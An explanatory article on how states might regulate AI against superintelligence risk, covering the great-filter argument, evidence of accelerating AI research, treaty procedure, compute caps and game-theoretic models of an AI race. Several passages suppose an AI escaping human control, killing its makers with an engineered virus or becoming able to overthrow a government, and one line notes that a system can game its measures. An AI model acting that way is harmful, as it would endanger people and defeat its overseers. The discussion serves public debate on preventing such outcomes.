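# International regulation of AI against superintelligence risk: what has been proposed, how fast it could be adopted, and why states struggle to coordinate

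## The case for regulating AI quickly, and what international regulation consists of

International regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules that several states agree on for how companies, armies and laboratories may build and use AI. Some are binding under international law, while others are declarations that governments can ignore without breaking any law. The most contested proposals concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built ASI, but several companies are trying to, and many researchers fear that people could lose control of it or that states would fight over it. As of December 2026, no binding agreement limits how capable an AI system may be, and much of the argument is about how quickly governments need one.

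### Garrett's argument from the silent sky

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, called for states to regulate AI quickly in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* (Acta Astronautica, 2024), arguing that AI may be what ends technical civilisations everywhere. His argument comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Astronomers have searched for sixty years and found no radio signal, laser pulse or giant structure that they can attribute to another civilisation, although the galaxy seems hospitable to life. Some explanations involve a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life from reaching the stage at which others could detect it. Garrett proposes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is that barrier.

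Garrett argues that AI advances faster than space settlement. AI research mostly needs computation and data, and AI can help to improve itself. Settling other planets means contending with energy, materials and the effects of space on the body. He thinks a self-sustaining settlement is many decades away, possibly centuries, while ASI could arrive within a few decades, and he expects every technical species to face ASI before it can settle other planets. A species that still lives on one planet has nowhere to recover from a mistake. Even before ASI exists, rival groups might give AI systems control of their weapons, and those systems could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Or an ASI might come to regard its makers as a drain on energy and space and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus.

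Civilisations should therefore fall silent soon after they become detectable. Garrett puts their typical lifetime at 100 to 200 years. In a popular article for The Conversation he shortened this to under 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, the date he gives for ASI on Earth. To compare such a lifetime with the observations he uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

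N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

R* is the rate at which the galaxy forms stars, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the number of planets suitable for life in each such system. Astronomers know these fairly well, and their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three terms are the chances that life begins on a suitable planet, that intelligence then evolves, and that the intelligent species develops advanced technology. Nobody knows these chances, but Garrett optimistically assumes that their product is also 0.1. L is the lifetime in years, so N = 0.01 L. A lifetime of 100 years gives one civilisation and 200 years gives two, in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars. Present radio telescopes cover a small patch of sky at a time, so they would very likely miss them.

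Garrett concludes that humanity should hurry to regulate AI, yet he gives little reason to think it can. Regulation, he writes, will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". States have different priorities, and some will be tempted to bend the rules even after agreeing to them. Research is spread over so many people and fields that enforcers would struggle to monitor it, and the technology will probably advance faster than any agreed rules. If ASI ends nearly every civilisation, it presumably ended some that saw it coming and tried to regulate it, so the more civilisations it ends, the less likely regulation is to work. Garrett does say that all civilisations probably misjudge how large the change will be, so regulation might still work for one that judges it correctly.

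### Does the silence point to AI?

The arithmetic is weaker evidence for a lifetime of 100 years than it appears, because the observations fit many other lifetimes about as well. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the three unknown terms. With a value of one in a million, N becomes 0.0000001 L, so even if civilisations lasted a million years each, the galaxy would hold a tenth of one on average. That would explain the silence without a catastrophe in our future. At the optimistic end, a lifetime of 10,000 years gives a hundred civilisations, and today's telescopes might well miss those too.

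A more damaging objection is that an ASI could survive after killing its makers. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter* (Lewis, 2015) argues that if hostile AI routinely wiped out civilisations like ours, we should expect to see it, or it should already have reached us and wiped us out. Machines tolerate space better than people do, and Garrett agrees that a post-biological civilisation could spread throughout the galaxy. He then treats the absence of any such civilisation as further support for the filter. That works only if the machines die as well, which might happen in a nuclear war but would not happen with the engineered virus.

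The earth scientist Craig Walton makes the same point in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. He finds it odd that an AI would be aggressive enough to exterminate its makers but never leave their planet. AI explains the lack of signs of alien civilizations only if it also reliably destroys itself before any of it spreads. Walton thinks it more plausible that intelligence is rare and that humanity is the first species in the galaxy to reach this stage.

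Perhaps the machines do spread, but we cannot see them. Robin Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and quiet otherwise, as Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) recounts. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes a quiet AI that is scattered thinly across the galaxy and avoids detectable activity because it is a poor use of resources. But hiding explains why we detect nothing only if every old civilisation and every probe manages to hide, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes. If AI is quiet, we also cannot infer from an empty sky whether its makers are dead.

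These arguments remove the support from astronomy for a deadline of a century or two, but they don't show that ASI is safe. Lewis's objection concerns what has happened elsewhere, and on Walton's view humanity may be the first to run the risk.

### The pace of AI on its own

The case for regulating AI quickly can be made from estimates of how soon AI might become dangerous enough to call for international rules and how long states take to bring such rules into effect, without the astronomy. If the danger could come sooner than the rules, governments have a reason to start work on them before they are sure of the danger.

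Some of the best recent evidence on the pace of AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press.

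*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster purchases of computing power, which money and chip supply would limit, do not alone explain it. This raises the possibility of a loop, known as recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But it judged that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

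The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the jump. The benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, and messier work may be speeding up less. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. However, some well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

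Governments that relied on Anthropic's public statements would have learned of the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

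Figures covering a longer period show the same trend. The newsletter Understanding AI ranks models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Task length therefore grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling roughly every five months. Models have improved since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

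Forecasters disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has solved problems that defeated specialists for decades, mostly problems whose answers are easy to verify. Patel thinks AI research is similar because a laboratory can measure whether a new training recipe gives a better model without knowing why. One critic replied that the hard part is defining a measure that a system cannot game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts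 text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop would run so far. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance before 2029 above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips and data, could deliver about ten years of progress in six months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance, if nothing slows development, of superintelligence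 able to overthrow the government within a year.

These forecasts are not all about the same thing, and an AI that only equals the best expert in each field falls short of ASI, but they are similar enough to test a timetable against. If governments opened talks in January 2027 and took five years to bring an agreement into force, it would bind from January 2032. That is after the date by which Patel expects AI to match every expert, and eight years before Erdil's median. Even on Erdil's figures, there is about a one in five chance that AI surpasses every human expert before January 2029, two years into the talks.

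### The case against haste

An agreement reached quickly can come too early, because negotiators can only write rules about the technology they know. A limit on training seemed natural when larger training runs produced most of the gains, but reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do better when they spend more computation on a problem after training. METR's finding that computing power does not explain Anthropic's acceleration also suggests that a rule about training runs alone could leave much progress untouched. Rules about capability face the measurement problem that Kinniment and colleagues describe. Treaty negotiators would also have to answer two questions that Lorica raised in response to METR's assessment: what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require.

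The usual reply is to keep the numerical limits adjustable. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could use the same procedure, though it helps more when a limit is set at the wrong level than when the limit applies to the wrong quantity. Waiting can also make regulation harder. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can steer a technology most easily while its effects are still hard to foresee, and that by the time they understand the effects, whole industries depend on it.

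Early rules may also protect the companies that are already ahead. An audit or a licence costs a small developer a larger share of its income than it costs a large one, and a leading company may welcome requirements that its rivals cannot afford. Supporters of regulation answer that the rules can apply only to the makers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. That would spare small firms, but it would do less for a challenger about to reach the frontier. A complete halt would preserve the current ranking of companies and countries.

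Governments could also abuse regulation. An authority that can inspect every large data centre and forbid training runs has a lot of power, and whoever controls it might keep the strongest AI for themselves. But leaving AI unregulated also concentrates power, in a few companies that know things about their models which no outsider can check. Shared control, a narrow mandate and a right of appeal would make abuse harder. Negotiators in a hurry are likely to skip these details, and this seems to be the greatest harm that comes from haste rather than from regulation itself.

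Slower AI would probably also mean later medicines and slower economic growth. Garrett's own paper faces a version of this problem, because his other remedy is settling other planets and he expects AI to be a key tool for doing so. Advocates of a slowdown reply that a late benefit still arrives, while humanity could not recover from losing control of an ASI. But the benefit does not arrive for people who die waiting for a medicine, and how much their loss should weigh depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Christiano puts the chance of disaster at about one half if companies press ahead as fast as they can. At those odds a few years' delay looks like a small sacrifice, but it may not to someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand.

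Part of the disagreement narrows if preparing an agreement is treated separately from applying it. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but agreed with Kokotajlo that the world needs a sensible plan and that, if superintelligence will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. Governments could draft the agreement and build the tools to inspect compliance now, and debate later when the limits should apply.

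### From negotiation to a rule in force

Even with a well-prepared text, governments must negotiate who takes part, what the agreement covers and how it is worded before they sign. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state that has signed subject to ratification is not yet bound by the treaty's terms, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, and many constitutions give the legislature a say in ratification. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification.

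In the United States, the president may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have voted for it, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier.

Presidents often avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty. Both are equally binding under international law, but they differ in domestic law. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Others rest on an act or resolution of Congress, which needs a majority in each house, as with the interim agreement of 1972 that limited American and Soviet missiles. An agreement that rests on presidential power alone cannot override a statute, and a later president can drop it easily. The United States joined the Paris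 Agreement on climate change by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved, so Senate approval does not guarantee that the United States will remain in an agreement.

A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. Each treaty sets its own condition for this, usually a minimum number of ratifications. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China would let either one delay it for everyone else, while one that required any twenty states could take effect without the countries that build frontier models. States that want to act sooner can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced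 it in 1995.

The last step is implementation. A treaty of this kind places its duties on governments, so each government must pass laws that bind its companies and pay someone to enforce them. The parties also need verification, a way to check that others are keeping the agreement. Without it, each state has reason to suspect the others of defection (continuing to race, openly or in secret) and so to keep racing itself.

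### What an inspector would count

Many proposals for AI rules settle on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that a developer may use to train a model. For language models, engineers estimate the total like this:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

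Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text that it processes in training. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer multiplies once and adds once for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

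6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow this model. Doubling both its parameters and its training tokens would quadruple the compute to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cap would forbid. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 180,000 days to train the smaller model, and 10,000 such chips would need about 18 days. Compute is an appealing target for regulation largely because a training run near the cap ties up thousands of expensive chips for weeks, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

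For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only that fraction. The estimate for a final training run also omits earlier experiments, generating synthetic training text, and the compute the finished model uses to answer questions. A developer who shifts effort to these can stay under a cap and still produce a stronger model. Better algorithms also get more ability from the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a fixed cap would permit more capable models every year.

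## Why rival states race even when both would prefer to slow down

A limit on AI training does little good if each state expects the others to break it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

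Governments are in a similar position. Each may prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but still race because it fears that a rival would continue if it stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when that fear leads to a race and what might prevent one.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to pause work on ASI or race to build it. The numbers below are invented for illustration and measure how good each outcome is for a state on an arbitrary scale. If both pause, each gets 6. If one races alone and no catastrophe follows, it gets 10 and the state that paused gets −5. If both race and no catastrophe follows, each gets 5. A catastrophe leaves both with −30, whoever caused it.

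Let q be the chance of catastrophe if one state races, and p the chance if both do. It is natural to make p larger than q, because a state with a competitor takes less care and because two projects can go wrong instead of one. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives:

racing alone = 10(1 − q) − 30q

pausing alone = −5(1 − q) − 30q

both racing = 5(1 − p) − 30p

| | Low risk (q = 5%, p = 8%) | High risk (q = 20%, p = 30%) |
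|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 | 6 |
| Racing alone | 8 | 2 |
| Both race | 2.2 | −5.5 |
| Pausing alone | −6.25 | −10 |

When the risk is low, a state whose rival pauses gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 2.2 by racing and −6.25 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both states race and each gets 2.2, although each would get 6 if both paused. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause don't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

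At high risk, a state whose rival pauses does better to pause too (a payoff of 6 rather than 2). If the rival races, racing is still less bad than pausing (−5.5 rather than −10). Each state therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them could leave to catch a hare. A mutual pause and a mutual race are now both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

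The remaining obstacle is trust, and the example allows us to calculate how much of it a state needs. If t is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

6t − 10(1 − t) > 2t − 5.5(1 − t),

which works out at t > 4.5/8.5, or about 53%.

The game changes from one kind to the other where racing alone is worth exactly as much as a mutual pause. Setting 10(1 − q) − 30q equal to 6 gives

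q = (10 − 6)/(10 + 30) = 10%.

Below 10%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they face a stag hunt, as long as racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. If q is 20%, racing stops being the best reply once p exceeds about 43%, and each state would then pause whatever the other did.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay of August 2026, derives the same kind of threshold. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The ratio in the example above is also nine, since victory adds 4 to the value of a mutual pause and catastrophe takes away 36. In both the essay and the example, the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. Fear of losing still matters, though, because it raises how sure a state must be that its rival will pause too. If pausing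 alone paid −50 instead of −5, a state in the high-risk game would have to be 91% sure that its rival would pause too.

### When governments disagree about the risk

Two governments that agree about everything except the risk could still have different incentives. Suppose state A believes the low estimates and state B the high ones. A races whatever B does. B would have kept to a mutual pause, but it can see that A will race, so it races too, even though it expects a payoff of −5.5. One sceptical government is enough to start the race, because both governments act on their own estimates, whatever the true risk is. Evidence that raises A's estimate of q from 5% to 15% could therefore do more to prevent a race than evidence that raises B's from 20% to 40%.

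Actual estimates of the risk fall on both sides of any such threshold. According to the LessWrong essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero.

Governments may also race because they misjudge each other. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, rightly or wrongly. In a stag hunt, a state that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will race, which gives the rival good reason to follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only the US government promotes the idea of a race to ASI, and that doing so could provoke China into one.

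### How much detection is enough?

Even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if cheats are likely to be caught. Suppose the two states in the low-risk game agree to pause, and each will start racing if it finds the other cheating. Let d be the chance that a state discovers a cheat early enough to respond. The cheat gets 8 if it escapes notice and 2.2 if it does not, so it does better to keep the agreement when

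6 > 8(1 − d) + 2.2d,

that is, when d > (8 − 6)/(8 − 2.2), or about 34%. The threat is credible because a state that has discovered a cheat does better to race than to go on pausing alone. The same threat would restrain sceptical state A in its dealings with worried state B.

So inspectors don't have to catch every violation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a similar case without the mathematics, arguing that because perfect verification is impossible, a pact should aim to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. But the 34% figure depends on the assumed payoffs. If the payoff for winning alone were 14 instead of 10, the necessary chance of detection would rise to about 60%. Inspectors also have to catch a cheating state before it builds an unbeatable lead.

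### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the racers choose how dangerous the race is, whereas the worked example treats the danger as fixed. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

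A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that event it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

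s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1,

and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ and e both equal to 1, this is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams make disaster likelier because each has less to lose: it probably wasn't going to win with the safer design.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

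| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak is tempted to make up for it by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Less enmity helps, and halving it lowers the 42% to 23%.

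There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to knowing nobody's capability, including their own, because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks, so the more dangerous rows of the table probably describe them better.

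The model assumes that every team has to race and that no team considers a disaster worse than a hated rival's victory. These assumptions make its conclusions about states pessimistic. The model doesn't fit a government that fears human extinction more than defeat.

### What later models change

Most of the models from 2025 and 2026 let the players hold back, and let catastrophe be worse than defeat. The closest to the worked example is by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has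 a chance x of coming first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and otherwise a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game. The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, it comes to 0.2 × 80 = 16, so a shared cost above 16 makes mutual restraint stable. Governments could reach that point by learning that the risk is greater than they thought, or by sharing the benefits of AGI so that A and B are closer together.

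*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a state has a strategic reason to race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) only if it would give that state a decisive military advantage. But losing control of a system that powerful would be disastrous for its maker too, and rivals might attack the data centres before it was finished. If rivals can steal the research, the leader gains little by racing, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. This seems right for a government that wants ASI for military dominance, but one that wants it for economic growth could reject the premise that only a military advantage justifies racing.

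States are also unlikely to be equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, and assumes from surveys of AI researchers that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, both race if they fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause without an agreement if they fear catastrophe enough. Between these extremes they face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does too. If one is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only chance of winning. An agreement would then have to offer the laggard something in return for stopping.

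Roussel and colleagues believe that a moratorium is becoming more feasible because people increasingly see ASI as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which are weak guides to what a government thinks in private. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is far more pessimistic, finding that once a race is under way, the prospect of a bigger catastrophe does not slow it down. The catastrophe would hit both players whoever caused it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying AGI with waiting. The same happens in the worked example if a second racer adds nothing to the danger (p = q). Against a racing rival, racing is then worth 5(1 − q) − 30q and pausing is worth −5(1 − q) − 30q. The difference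 is 10(1 − q), and it would be the same if the loss from catastrophe were 3,000 instead of 30. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss, and this region grows with the size of the catastrophe.

Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to timing, since Abraham and colleagues study states still deciding whether to race. Judging by the worked example, it matters at least as much whether joining a race makes it more dangerous. When q is 20% and p is 30%, pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races if a catastrophe would mean a loss of more than 75. A second racer probably does add to the danger if it pushes the leader to cut testing short, but it adds little if the leader is far enough ahead to ignore it.

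Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, and sharing the prize so that coming second is less disastrous. Liability seems hard to apply between states, because no court could collect after an existential catastrophe. Tan accepts this limit on enforcement but expects liability to act as a deterrent beforehand. States could more plausibly write prize-sharing into a treaty.

Rivals can also avoid a race without pausing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, and think the results may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the most capable AI is ahead of it. If the risk is low compared with the profits, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer self-sustaining, and the firms can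 keep pace with safety research. In the middle range, they may keep racing or keep pace with safety research. Faster safety research favours restraint but does not rule out a race.

In the middle range, restraint depends heavily on what outsiders can observe. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and a firm that secretly races during this interval gains a lead that its rival cannot reverse. Restraint therefore lasts only if the interval is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by admitting independent evaluators such as METR. METR found that Anthropic's public report understated the company's acceleration, which shows how much outsiders can miss.

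Partial transparency can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, each unsure whether its rival would ever stop. With little trust, both race until a disaster occurs, and with a lot of trust they almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn that its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes safe again only when detection is very fast.

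These results conflict less with those of Armstrong and colleagues than they seem to, because the teams in that model learn how strong their rivals are but choose a level of safety only once. They therefore cannot reward a rival for restraint or punish it for cutting corners. A state is tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is strong, but it has a reason to keep its word when it learns that the rival has kept its own.

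### What a game between two states leaves out

Companies, not governments, build most frontier models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of those resources go to speed and the existential risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each would expect to be worse off if it reached AGI. A government that has promised other states to show restraint would therefore have to restrain its own companies too. The model supports merging firms as one remedy, but this would concentrate power.

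The worked example also ignores the risk that inspectors looking for forbidden work might see military and commercial secrets, because civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often identical. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe this as a "dead zone" for arms control. If inspections reduced each state's payoff by 2, a mutual pause would be worth 4 instead of 6. The risk at which the low-risk game becomes a stag hunt would rise from 10% to 15%, and the chance of detection needed to hold a pause at low risk would double to about 69%. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI recognisable. This could make weapons easier to regulate, but it would not by itself stop anyone from building ASI in a civilian laboratory.

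States may also care about their position relative to a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Under this formula, a state that pauses alone always loses security. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so it can't be used to judge whether rivalry outweighs the fear of one, but the worked example can. If each state in that example subtracts ψ times its rival's payoff from its own, then at high risk a mutual pause is worth 6 − 6ψ and racing alone is worth 2 + 10ψ. Even modest rivalry could therefore undo the effect of a shared fear, because once ψ exceeds one quarter, racing alone is worth more than a mutual pause and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

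A pause can fail in more ways when more states are involved. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, cites Thomas Schelling's work on games with many players, in which each player bears only a small share of the harm it does and so has less reason to hold back. That applies less well to a catastrophe that would destroy every state, because a state's own loss doesn't shrink when others suffer too. Trust is the greater problem. If each rival is 90% likely to keep a pause, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five rivals but 48% with seven, and a state needs 53% at high risk. For now, few states have the computing power to build frontier models, but that number will grow if training becomes cheaper.

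Repeated dealings can help, because a state that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. If the low-risk game repeats indefinitely and the states always detect cheating, a pause holds as long as each values the next round at least 34% as much as the present one. This is the same number as for detection because the future loss deters cheating in the same way as the chance of being caught. But AGI may end the repetition, so Abraham and colleagues give it some chance of arriving in every round, after which no state can punish a cheat by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is harder to sustain the more likely AGI is to arrive soon. This is a reason to seek an early agreement that does not depend on knowing exactly how dangerous ASI would be.

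Some governments may not want a mutual pause at all. If a mutual race were worth 9 to each state without a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe were 2%, its expected value would be 8.2, compared with 6 for a pause, so neither state would have reason to negotiate a pause. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a state that can gain a lasting lead in secret has little reason to show rivals its progress.

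## How long earlier treaties on dangerous technologies took

States have taken between 14 weeks and 17 years from the start of talks to bring a treaty on a dangerous technology or a similar threat into force, and sometimes they have failed. The table gives the dates for six attempts, counting the two conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident as one. Choosing the event that prompted each attempt is partly a matter of judgement. For example, the table dates the ozone problem from the first scientific warning in 1974, but one could also date it from the discovery of the hole over Antarctica in 1985.

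| Agreement | Trigger | Talks opened | Signature | Entry into force | Talks to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Bombing of Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 14 June 1946 | Never | Never | Failed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Fallout from the Castle Bravo test, 1 March 1954 | 31 October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 4 years 11 months |
| Chernobyl conventions on notification and assistance | Reactor explosion, 26 April 1986 | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 (notification), 26 February 1987 (assistance) | 14 weeks and 7 months |
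| Montreal Protocol | Warning about ozone loss, 28 June 1974 | 20 January 1982 (parent convention), 1 December 1986 (protocol) | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 6 years 11 months from the first talks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Gas attack at Ypres, 22 April 1915 | 17 March 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Emergency declaration on Covid-19, 30 January 2020 | 1 December 2021 | Not yet possible | Not in force | 5 years so far |

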